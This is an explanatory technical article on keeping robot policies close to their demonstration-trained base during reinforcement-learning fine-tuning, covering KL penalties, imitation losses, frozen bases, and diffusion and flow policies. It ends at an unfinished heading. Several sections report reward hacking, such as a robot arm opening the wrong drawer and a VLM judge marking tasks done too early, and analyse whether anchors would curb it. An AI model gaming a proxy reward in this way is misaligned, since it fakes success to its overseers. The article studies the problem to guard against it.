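# Anchoring Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Robot Policies to the Demonstration-Trained Base Policy

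## Why would a robot policy trained on demonstrations need an anchor during reinforcement learning?

A robot policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors into its next movement. Engineers often train one in two stages. First, the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, typically of a person steering the robot by remote control. The result is the base policy. Then the robot practises the task, in simulation or on hardware, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the actions that earned a high score more likely. This RL fine-tuning can correct the base policy's mistakes, but it can also lead to behaviour very different from anything a person demonstrated. An anchor is any method that keeps the policy close to the base policy throughout fine-tuning.

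In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated task in which a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above is already partly open, and the arm succeeds if it pulls the middle drawer out by at least 54 mm. Their base policy, trained only with supervised learning, succeeded in 17% of executions, so RL had plenty to improve.

### Copying a demonstrator

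Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on recorded pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took next. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the total disagreement between its actions and the recorded ones. As Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) set out in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, the measure of disagreement depends on the network and can be a distance between numbers, a next-token loss for models that emit actions as tokens, or a denoising loss for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a movement step by step. The total measures only agreement with the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached, not whether the robot completes a task such as opening a drawer.

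Errors can compound when the robot reaches situations outside the demonstrations. If the gripper arrives a few millimetres to the left of the handle, a view that no demonstration contains, the next action is a little worse and leads to a view even less like the demonstrations. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which the physical system damps disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. They prove that in these problems any smooth, deterministic imitator still makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. For discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, earlier theory gave at most polynomial growth.

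The proof leaves open some ways to avoid exponential error growth, and current robot policies use them. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions at once and executes it before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that chunking prevents exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback. That is roughly the case for an arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded gripper positions. For systems that lack this stability, they show that adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording prevents exponential growth. So compounding error is a weaker argument for RL than it looks, at least for a chunked policy on a well-controlled arm.

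Imitation is also limited by the demonstrator's skill, since even a perfect copy would open drawers no faster or more reliably than the demonstrator did. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, give this as a reason to go beyond imitation. Their system, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. After practicing on the robot and receiving human corrections, it more than doubled its output per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate.

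### Where the reward comes from

RL trains a policy to maximize the total reward, a numerical score, that it can expect over an episode, rather than to match the demonstrator. In the common actor-critic form, the policy (the actor) chooses actions, and a second network (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Training makes actions more likely if they did better than the estimate and less likely if they did worse. This requires someone to supply the reward.

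The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *MARVL* (2026) describes such sparse rewards as ubiquitous and as a serious obstacle to efficient training, since an arm that just misses the handle gets the same reward as one that never comes near it. A base policy that sometimes succeeds eases the problem because RL can reinforce those successes. Amin and colleagues use a variant in which a person labels each episode as a success or a failure, each step subtracts one point, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty. This reward favors policies that are fast as well as successful.

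Engineers can also write a denser reward by hand. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the hand-written rewards in the Meta-World benchmark, which give credit for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards its goal. These rewards need exact positions that a real robot may not have, and they risk teaching a suboptimal policy. For instance, a gripper that hovers beside the handle could keep receiving reward for being close to it.

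Learned visual reward models are meant to remove that work. One such model, Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), takes a video and an instruction and estimates, for each frame, progress between 0 and 1 and the probability of success. It starts from a vision-language model (VLM) of about four billion parameters and is trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Expert videos have progress labels that rise steadily from start to finish. The right progress labels for failed attempts are unknown, so the model learns from comparisons between two videos instead. Some training examples pair a video with the wrong instruction and set progress to zero, to cover cases where the robot performs the wrong task correctly.

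Each of these signals is a proxy reward, meaning that training optimises it in place of what the designer wants. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the proxy without achieving the intended task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a case in which an off-the-shelf VLM judged a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never succeeded, because the VLM repeatedly marked the task as complete too early.

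A policy can fail because it exploits the reward model or because the reward signal is too flat or noisy to learn from, so low true success alone does not prove exploitation. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) plots success as perceived by the reward model against true success on 40 tasks. It diagnoses reward hacking where perceived success is high but true success is low, and a weak signal where both are low. When GPT-5 and Gemini served as reward models, the failures came mainly from reward hacking, while failures with the paper's own reward model came more often from a weak signal. All the policies started from random actions, so there was no base policy to anchor to. The experiments therefore show that visual rewards can be exploited, but they do not test whether an anchor would have helped.

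The exploit is harder to notice in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues call it a wrong-object failure, in which the arm performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name, here the upper drawer. When they trained against Robometer, these failures rose together with true successes, so someone watching only the success rate would have missed the problem.

### Drift that has nothing to do with a bad reward

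A policy can also go wrong under a perfect reward. The most common worry is that performance will collapse early in fine-tuning, when the policy is competent but the critic is often random, so the first updates rely on uninformative value estimates. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid locomotion, warns that such updates can rapidly erode the previously learned style of movement, and trains the critic alone for 5,000 iterations before updating the policy. *ADEPT* (2026), on dexterous insertion, freezes the actor for 20 epochs, then cuts its learning rate to a hundredth of the pretraining value. In two simulated walking tasks in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the return fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 of a million steps.

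The evidence is mixed on how to keep a new critic from harming the policy. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, study a frozen base policy with a small learned correction on top. Without preparation, their hardest task, inserting a peg from the side, failed entirely. Including about 20,000 recorded steps of the base policy in the critic's training data fixed this. Training the critic separately beforehand did not help and often hurt, partly because a bonus for randomness outweighed the task reward. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further and lets a new critic steer the actor during a warm-up of only 0.5% of training. This generally improved later results, most clearly on the harder block-manipulation tasks. A new critic is apparently a danger only until it has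 learned enough, which can take very little time.

This matters for anchoring because the risk of early collapse passes once the critic is accurate, so an anchor used only to get through the first few thousand updates is no longer needed after that. The risk of exploitation instead grows as training continues, because there is more opportunity to find and reinforce errors in the reward.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy forget other skills. A generalist VLA may be able to open drawers, fold towels and make coffee. If fine-tuning rewards only drawer opening, nothing in the objective preserves towel folding, and changes to the shared weights can degrade it. Ma and colleagues cite avoiding forgetting as an advantage of freezing the base, but their headline results are success rates and learning speed on the task being trained. A frozen network keeps its old skills by construction, at least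 with the correction switched off. How much an unfrozen network would have forgotten is an empirical question, and success rates on the trained task don't measure it.

Finally, reinforcement learning without an anchor can make the robot's motion rough or unsafe. Human demonstrators tend to move smoothly and avoid slamming the cabinet, and a cloned policy learns some of that restraint without anyone specifying it. A success reward gives the same score to a gentle pull and a violent one, and a penalty per step may favour the violent one. There is little direct evidence of this problem, but Amin and colleagues remark in a footnote that using classifier-free guidance to push their policy too hard towards high-advantage actions can drive it to the extremes of its action range and produce aggressive behaviour.

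Engineers notice collapse because it lowers the measured reward on the training curve. Forgetting and rough motion may leave that reward unchanged, and exploitation raises it.

### The devices

Correcting a trusted controller is an older idea than the current policies. Ma and colleagues trace residual RL to work in 2018 and 2019 that added learned corrections to hand-written controllers, which imitation-trained networks later replaced. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) observed that pretrained value estimates often drifted far from their initial values during fine-tuning, and that a warm start kept them steady. Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, reviewed 169 papers up to February 2025 and found only a few early works on RL fine-tuning of generative policies.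 Since then, RL fine-tuning has spread to large models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLA with a seven-billion-parameter language backbone, and Amin and colleagues trained a full VLA with RL on real robots.

The table lists the main kinds of anchor. Its example of an imitation loss, Refined Policy Distillation, comes from the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

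| Anchor | How it works | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new action distribution lies from the base policy's | Any behaviour the base policy gives some probability, at a price |
| Imitation loss | Adds a penalty for disagreeing with the base policy's or the demonstrator's actions; Refined Policy Distillation uses squared error | Any behaviour, at a price, and most cheaply in situations the loss does not sample |
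| Frozen base with correction | Adds a small learned output to each base action, scaled by a factor such as 0.1 (Ma and colleagues) | Each action within a narrow band, though offsets can add up over an episode |
| Noise steering | Leaves a diffusion policy untouched and learns which noise to feed it; one version selects among 24 fixed noise sequences (Luo and colleagues) | The choice among actions the base policy can already generate |
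| Restart from the checkpoint | Begins each round of training from the pretrained weights, using the data gathered so far (Amin and colleagues) | Anything within a round, but weight changes do not pile up across rounds |
| Frozen layers | Trains only part of the network, such as the final layers that output actions | The actions, with no fixed bound; the frozen features stay as they were |

A KL penalty discourages changes in the probabilities of actions, a bounded correction limits how far each action can change, and freezing layers keeps some of the weights fixed. Freezing layers constrains behaviour much less than it may seem to, because a change in a small action head can still send the arm to another drawer.

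### Why a trust region is not an anchor

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm in much of this work, has a trust region, which limits how far one update moves the policy from the previous one but does not anchor it to the demonstration-trained base policy. PPO divides the new probability of an action by its probability under the policy that collected the latest data, and it clips that ratio to a band around 1. *ADEPT* sets the band at 5% either way. After the update, the new policy collects fresh data and becomes the point of comparison for the next update.

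Suppose the choice of drawer came down to a single decision, and the base policy picked the upper drawer with probability 0.14. If no probability may change by more than 5% of its own value per update, forty of these small updates can still raise it to about 0.75, and a hundred can raise it to about 0.99. This calculation is idealised, since PPO's clip removes the incentive for larger steps without strictly preventing them. An anchor would compare each new policy with the original 0.14.

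Schroeder and colleagues train their reward model, itself a language model, with an objective that uses a clipped ratio to compare the model with its own recent version and a separate KL penalty to compare it with the fixed model from before RL. The term "reference policy" can obscure whether the comparison is with a fixed model or a changing one. In Amin and colleagues' method, it means a mixture of human behaviour and all the policies deployed so far, so it changes as data accumulates. Their method ties each round to the original model by returning to the pretrained checkpoint. They found this useful "for avoiding drift over multiple iterations", but allowed that continuing to train the latest model might also work.

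### Stable learning is a different goal from honest reward

Roboticists anchor mostly to keep learning stable and to reduce the number of trials it takes. Both reasons would apply equally if the reward were perfect. Ma and colleagues freeze the base policy to keep refinement stable, and report that their method converges about five times faster than earlier ones and reaches a similar final success rate. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Refined Policy Distillation keeps its RL agent close to a VLA's actions so that training stays steady under sparse rewards and changes of camera viewpoint. Amin and colleagues explain that staying near a reference matters when training takes many gradient steps on the same data.

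Many of the experiments take their reward from the simulator's own record of the task, which leaves far less to exploit than a reward judged from camera images. Their success is therefore not evidence that an anchor prevents exploitation. Liu and colleagues found that, with a simulator reward, PPO could fine-tune a VLA directly, with no added imitation stage during RL, so a policy may need little anchoring when its reward is reliable.

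There is also reason to doubt that keeping the policy close to the base policy would work. An anchor penalises or blocks departures from what the base policy does, but the base policy in the drawer task already opened the wrong drawer in about one execution in seven. RL could make that mistake more common just by shifting probability between things the robot was already doing, without introducing any new movement.

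## What does a KL penalty toward the base policy allow and forbid?

The KL penalty on a behaviour depends on how likely the base policy was to produce it, not on how far the arm moves or what it breaks. The penalty can therefore prevent a harmless one-centimetre correction that the base policy would almost never make, yet allow the robot to open the wrong drawer twice as often as the base policy did.

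### The penalised objective and its optimum

Write π for the policy in training, π0 for the base policy and τ for a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode. The KL divergence KL(π‖π0) is the average of log(π(τ)/π0(τ)) over the trajectories that π produces. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and infinite if π ever does something to which π0 gives no probability at all. Training maximises

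E[r(τ)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where r is the total reward of an episode, the average runs over π's own trajectories, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the second term the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even when the reward is perfect. They write about language models, but the algebra is the same for robots. With the penalty, the best policy is

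π\*(τ) = π0(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponential tilt. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π0) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in π0 cancel and leave β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

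Suppose the base policy succeeds in 20% of episodes, and success earns a reward of 1 at the end. The tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). That gives 40% success at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the policy becomes the base policy with its failures filtered out, and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches ln 5, or 1.6 nats. A larger divergence can't increase the reward, because every episode already succeeds.

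The tilt leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outcomes unchanged. If a reward in the drawer task gave 1 for either drawer, the tilt at β = 0.5 would raise the correct drawer from 17% to 42% and the wrong one from 14% to 35%. An exploit can also become more likely when it scores lower than success. Luo and colleagues derive from the tilt that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more likely whenever its mean reward exceeds the mean over the executions it competes with. They then tested this prediction on robots.

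A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If a designer replaces a single success reward of 1 with a dense reward of up to 1 per step over 200 steps, the same β gives a KL penalty up to 200 times weaker relative to the reward.

### From one decision to a whole episode

A robot policy picks one action, or one action chunk, at a time. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio π(τ)/π0(τ), leaving one factor per decision. The trajectory KL is therefore the expected sum of the per-decision KLs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity for an agent's whole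 lifetime. An implementation can subtract β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) from the reward at each step, which is the form that *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives for PPO.

A per-decision KL figure is hard to interpret without the number of decisions. At 0.01 nats each, 200 decisions add up to 2 nats, enough to turn a 20% success rate into 100%. The average can also hide large changes at individual decisions. If the policy chooses a drawer in a single decision, doubling the wrong-drawer rate from 14% to 28% can add 0.07 nats there and nothing elsewhere. Averaged over 200 decisions, that is about 0.0003 nats each, too small to notice on a training curve.

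The sum also covers only the situations the new policy visits. A generalist VLA fine-tuned only on drawer tasks therefore incurs no penalty for forgetting how to fold towels, unless the KL is also computed on towel-folding states.

If the reference moves during training instead of staying at π0, a KL penalty, like a trust region, does not anchor the policy to π0. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which studies language models, measures KL from a running average of the policy's own weights. In its simplified model of training, where the gradient is constant, the gap between the policy and this average settles at a fixed size while both keep moving.

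### A cap on how often anything can happen

Take any outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, and sort all trajectories by whether it occurred. Let p be its frequency under the base policy and q its frequency under the new one. The trajectory KL then splits exactly into the divergence between the two frequencies,

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

plus the divergence among trajectories within each group, weighted by how often the new policy lands in that group. The within-group terms cannot be negative, so the trajectory KL can never be smaller than kl(q, p). Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, combine the same two facts about KL to prove limits on learning in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

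A limit on trajectory KL thus caps how often each outcome can occur, including outcomes nobody measured, whatever the reward or training algorithm. The last column of the table gives the β at which the tilt produces each change when the reward is 1 for that outcome and 0 for everything else.

| Change in an outcome's frequency | Least trajectory KL (nats) | β that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% to 28% | 0.07 | 1.15 |
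| 20% to 90% | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 | 0.11 |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 0.07 |

The penalty restrains behaviours that the base policy almost never shows, but barely restrains those it already shows. At β = 0.2, doubling the wrong-drawer rate incurs a penalty of 0.013 units of reward. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 50% incurs a penalty of 1.24, more than the exploit could ever add in reward. As the third row shows, learning a task that the base policy completes once in a thousand attempts incurs nearly as large a penalty as the rare exploit, because the penalty does not distinguish a rare mistake from a rare success. The base policy therefore needs good coverage, meaning that it has to give usable probability to the actions a better policy would take.

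Unlearning a common mistake also takes little KL divergence from the base policy. Eliminating the wrong-drawer failures altogether takes as little as 0.15 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly interfere with a reward that scored those failures correctly.

A small KL divergence from the base policy can allow a substantial gain in reward. When the policy is tilted only weakly toward higher reward, the gain in expected reward is roughly the square root of 2 × KL × the variance of the reward under the base policy. From a base success rate of 20%, the first 0.01 nats can therefore add nearly six percentage points. Korbak and colleagues cite a similar square-root relation from language-model training, where it held throughout the run, and note that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why. A small KL divergence can also noticeably increase the frequency of an exploit that is already common under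 the base policy.

A KL penalty keeps rare outcomes rare only if the limit on divergence is tight enough. Cohen and colleagues write that the penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the base policy, but a limit of 1 nat would still allow the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to rise to about 9.5%. A limit that loose gives no meaningful protection against injury to a person or damage to an expensive robot.

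The penalised optimum is safer than this cap suggests, because the policy departs from the base only as far as the reward gained outweighs the added KL penalty. At β = 0.2, the tilt raises the exploit's probability from one in a million to only about 1.5 in ten thousand. But halving β from 0.108 to 0.054 raises it from 1% to 99%. An engineer who lowers β in stages to speed up learning might therefore see nothing wrong until the stage at which the exploit becomes the policy's dominant behaviour.

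Training also has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. A run of about 5,000 episodes, the size that Luo and colleagues used, would probably never sample a behaviour that the base policy produces once in a million. This gives some protection, but a policy that changes gradually can still reach a rare behaviour through a series of less rare ones.

Base rates this low are also very hard to measure. If an exploit never appears in 512 test executions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its base rate is below about 0.6%. Raising the rate from 0.6% to 50% takes only 1.9 nats of KL divergence.

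The cap is relative to the base policy, which may differ from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never opened the wrong drawer but the clone does so 14% of the time, KL(demonstrator‖clone), the measure that cloning minimises, is only 0.15 nats on this outcome. A fine-tuned policy π that keeps the 14% error rate incurs no penalty, yet KL(π‖demonstrator) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be close to the clone, and the clone close to the demonstrator, without the policy being close to the demonstrator.

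### When the world is random

The derivation of the tilt assumed that training could choose any distribution over trajectories, but a robot chooses only its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that this limit makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the tilt also shifts the odds of events the robot does not control, such as whether a handle slips.

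Suppose the robot can pull gently for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or pull hard for a 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 0. The base policy does each half the time, and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.2. Tilting the base policy's trajectory distribution toward high reward puts 83% of the probability on hard pulls, and 99% of those succeed. No policy can achieve that success rate, because the robot's choice of pull doesn't change the 40% chance that a hard pull succeeds. A robot that pulled hard 83% of the time would earn 0.42 on average, less than the base policy's 0.45. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also traces it to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics.

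Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the policy. The solution is again a tilt, but now at each decision, with π(a|s) proportional to π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q is the expected future reward minus future penalties. In the example, the robot then pulls hard 38% of the time. With a 0-or-1 success reward, the trajectory tilt causes less distortion. It still overstates the chance of lucky outcomes, but it favours whichever action more often leads to success under the base policy, so it does not prefer the gamble.

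Recent VLA methods start from the per-decision form. Amin and colleagues and *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both write the target as the reference policy times exp(A/β), where A is the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the reference policy's average. This is exact for a single decision but approximate over an episode, because A is calculated as if the reference policy takes over after the action. *VLAW* simplifies further by giving weight 1 to actions from successful episodes and 0 to the rest, then training on the successful episodes as if they were demonstrations.

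The outcome cap still holds when the dynamics are random. The transition probabilities still cancel from the KL, and the sorting argument doesn't require any policy to be able to produce the tilted distribution. Randomness can only raise the KL needed to reach a target success rate above the minimum, or make the target unreachable. If the handle slips in 30% of attempts whatever the robot does, no policy can reach 90% success, however far it moves from the base policy.

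### What a shift costs a Gaussian policy

For continuous actions, the simplest policy outputs a mean action μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the action from the corresponding Gaussian. If fine-tuning shifts the mean by Δμ and leaves σ unchanged, the KL divergence from the base policy for that decision is ‖Δμ‖²/2σ² nats.

Say the base policy reaches 10 mm to the left of the handle. Fully correcting the error adds 12.5 nats of KL divergence if σ is 2 mm, and 0.5 nats if σ is 10 mm. At β = 0.2, the penalties are 2.5 and 0.1 units of reward. If success earns a reward of 1, the full correction is not worth making in the first case but clearly is in the second. The two cases differ only in the base policy's confidence. Doubling the wrong-drawer rate can add as little as 0.07 nats, while the confident policy's 10 mm correction adds almost 200 times as much. A single Gaussian may not achieve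 that minimum because it has only one peak, but policies that can represent several distinct movements come closer to it.

The KL penalty grows with the square of the shift, so spreading a correction over several actions reduces the total penalty. If each action is a small displacement, ten shifts of 1 mm bring the gripper to the same place as one of 10 mm. At σ = 2 mm, the ten small shifts incur a total penalty of 1.25 nats, a tenth of the penalty for the single shift. This favours smooth corrections, which is desirable, but it also means that slow drift towards an exploit incurs little penalty.

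Becoming more precise also increases the KL. Halving σ with the mean unchanged adds 0.32 nats per action dimension. For an arm with seven action dimensions, that is 2.2 nats per decision, or more than 200 nats over 100 decisions. A cap based on 200 nats excludes practically nothing. For a reward of 1 to make that much precision worthwhile, β would have to be below 0.005, far below the 0.07 at which the one-in-a-million exploit reaches 50%. The conflict is less severe if the policy sharpens only some decisions. Still, a large measured KL on a continuous policy may reflect only greater precision, and it gives little assurance about rare outcomes.

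### When the base policy is confident in the wrong places

Cloning fits the policy only at the recorded states, so its loss does not constrain σ elsewhere. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined a policy for a simulated five-fingered hand that unlatches and opens a door. The policy's variance was fairly small along the demonstrations and collapsed to nearly zero away from them, falling further as cloning continued.

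The penalty pulls hardest towards a poor action in those unfamiliar states, where RL fine-tuning has the most to correct. The pull is proportional to (a − μ0)/σ0², where μ0 and σ0 are the base policy's mean and standard deviation, so a tenfold fall in σ0 makes it a hundred times stronger. To test whether low variance was causing bad training, Rudner and colleagues fixed the base policy's mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of optimal performance and reduced only the variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or grew more slowly. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

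Setting a minimum variance limits the explosion but does not solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. The base policy's variance needs to rise away from the data. Rudner and colleagues achieved this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar recorded examples and becomes uncertain when there are none.

The paper's most convincing experiment compared base policies that had the same mean actions, which opened a door about 80% of the time, and differed only in how they computed their variance. Fine-tuning reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, it reached at most 20% and then deteriorated, even though all of those variances had a floor of about 0.01. In the main comparison, the new method reached 90% success within 100,000 steps of practice,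 while AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many. The extra computation was modest for small datasets, but with 15,000 recorded points an epoch took 47 seconds instead of 12.

These simulated tasks used compact state descriptions (39 numbers for the door), and Rudner and colleagues left image inputs to future work. Robot learning has since moved towards flow-matching VLAs. Amin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues note that such models do not readily provide the action probabilities that a conventional policy gradient needs, and both train by supervised learning instead. The exploding gradient in this exact form is specific to Gaussian policies, but other kinds of base policy can also be confidently wrong in states away from their training data.

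Fixing the confidence also loosens the anchor in unfamiliar situations, where a learned reward may be least reliable too. For the extreme case of an ideal Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and does not shrink with more demonstrations. This is because no past data can refute the hypothesis that the demonstrator acts normally until the event and then maximises reward. An imitator with a broad prior must therefore give that hypothesis some probability, which RL can amplify.

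No robot network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and variance collapse is the opposite error. But the two results together suggest that better calibration alone cannot solve the problem. In states the demonstrations don't cover, the penalty holds the robot to bad actions if the base policy is overconfident, and fails to constrain it if the base policy is suitably uncertain, because neither policy has information about which departures are good. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they have no tractable version to test.

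### The other direction

KL is not symmetric. The penalty discussed so far, KL(π‖π0), is called reverse KL and averages over what the new policy does. Forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over what the base policy does. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty discourages behaviour that is unlikely under the base policy, while the forward penalty discourages giving up behaviour that the base policy supports.

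Many imitation losses are equivalent to forward KL. Minimising next-token loss on actions sampled from the base policy also minimises KL(π0‖π), because the two differ only by a constant. Choosing between a KL penalty and such a loss as the anchor therefore also means choosing the direction of the KL.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows with a Taylor expansion that the choice between reverse and forward KL hardly matters while the fine-tuned policy is close to the base policy. For example, doubling the wrong-drawer rate adds at least 0.07 nats of reverse KL or 0.06 of forward KL. The two penalties differ more for larger changes. Raising the probability of an exploit from one in a million to 50% adds 6.2 nats of reverse KL but only 0.69 of forward KL. Abandoning one of two equally common ways to grasp a handle adds 0.69 nats of reverse KL but makes forward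 KL infinite.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under the forward penalty as β π0/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With base success at 20%, this gives 45%, 65% and 85% success at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.2, not far from the tilt. If instead an exploit with a base probability of one in a million earns reward 1 and everything else earns 0, then at β = 0.2 the reverse penalty holds the exploit to 0.015%, while the forward penalty lets it reach 80%. Forward KL only requires the base policy's ordinary behaviours to keep some probability, and here a fifth of their original probability is enough. An imitation loss of this kind, used alone, therefore preserves old behaviours well but gives little protection against a rare exploit that training finds.

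Forward KL avoids the exploding gradient. For Gaussians, its penalty has the new policy's variance in the denominator instead of the base policy's, so a collapsed σ0 no longer magnifies the gradient. Widening the new policy's distribution can also reduce the penalty for a shifted mean, but it makes movements less precise.

Experiments on language models have not settled whether forward or reverse KL trains better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found reverse KL better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, but its reference was a rough heuristic built from the current policy, and reverse KL made the model imitate it too closely. This fits the theory reasonably well, since reverse KL is only as good as its reference.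 A base policy that opens the right drawer 17% of the time is a poor reference, but reverse KL still comes out ahead in the rare-exploit calculation.

A forward KL penalty toward the base policy protects old skills better than a reverse KL penalty, provided that it is computed on states that involve those skills. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RL tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL, because RL can move one behaviour towards higher reward and leave the others alone, whereas supervised training has to fit the model to all the new data. This argument doesn't count against the penalty, because the forward KL in supervised fine-tuning measures distance to a new training target, not to the base policy.

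## How is the anchor applied to diffusion and flow policies?

For a Gaussian policy, the KL divergence from the base policy can be computed with a simple formula. Diffusion and flow policies produce an action without giving its probability, so the ordinary KL penalty can't be computed directly. Several fine-tuning methods avoid this problem, and each could include an anchor to the base policy. But DPPO, which much of the later work extends or uses for comparison, has no explicit anchor.

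### Why an action's probability is hard to compute

A diffusion policy starts with random noise, a^K, in the shape of an action chunk. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current chunk from the chunk itself and the robot's observation s. The sampler removes some of that noise to get the mean of the next chunk, then adds a little fresh noise to it. After K steps, the robot executes the result, a^0.

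Every step in this denoising chain has a Gaussian distribution, but the finished action does not. Many different chains can end in the same action, and its probability density adds up all of them:

π(a^0|s) = ∫ p(a^K) π(a^(K−1)|a^K, s) ⋯ π(a^0|a^1, s) da^1 ⋯ da^K.

*Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO can't be applied directly because of this integral. For a chunk of four actions with seven numbers each and 20 denoising steps, the integral has 560 dimensions, and almost every factor in the integrand contains a neural network. A KL penalty needs the log-ratio of two such integrals at every decision, one for the fine-tuned policy and one for the base.

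A flow policy turns initial noise into an action by following a velocity that the network predicts, normally without adding more noise. Each starting noise leads to one action, so computing the action's density doesn't require summing over chains. The density still depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around its path, and calculating this requires derivatives of the network all along the path. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) tested this type of calculation on diffusion policies. It improved a simulated hopping robot, though no more than the paper's own method did, and took more time and memory. On Can, a task in which an arm puts a drinks can in a bin, the success rate fell to zero.

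### DPPO makes every denoising step a decision

The method that Ren and colleagues propose, DPPO, avoids the integral by changing what counts as a decision.

1. The policy denoises a chunk as usual, and DPPO stores the intermediate chunks along with the finished one.
2. Each denoising step becomes a decision. Its input is the observation plus the current noisy chunk, and its output is the next, cleaner chunk.
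3. The reward is zero until the robot executes the finished chunk.
4. A critic estimates the expected reward from the state of the environment alone. Every step in the chain shares the resulting advantage, with a discount for the noisier steps.
5. Each step is Gaussian with a known mean and noise level, so PPO can compute the probability ratio exactly.

Counting each denoising step as a decision makes episodes long. In Square, where an arm places a square nut on a rod, an episode has up to 100 chunks, so training ten denoising steps per chunk gives up to 1,000 decisions. Earlier work had conjectured that policy gradients would fail for this reason, but Ren and colleagues found that they work well when the policy starts from demonstrations. Their critic does not take the half-denoised action as input. A critic that did performed better on the hopping robot but worse on the harder tasks.

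### The KL divergence over a denoising chain

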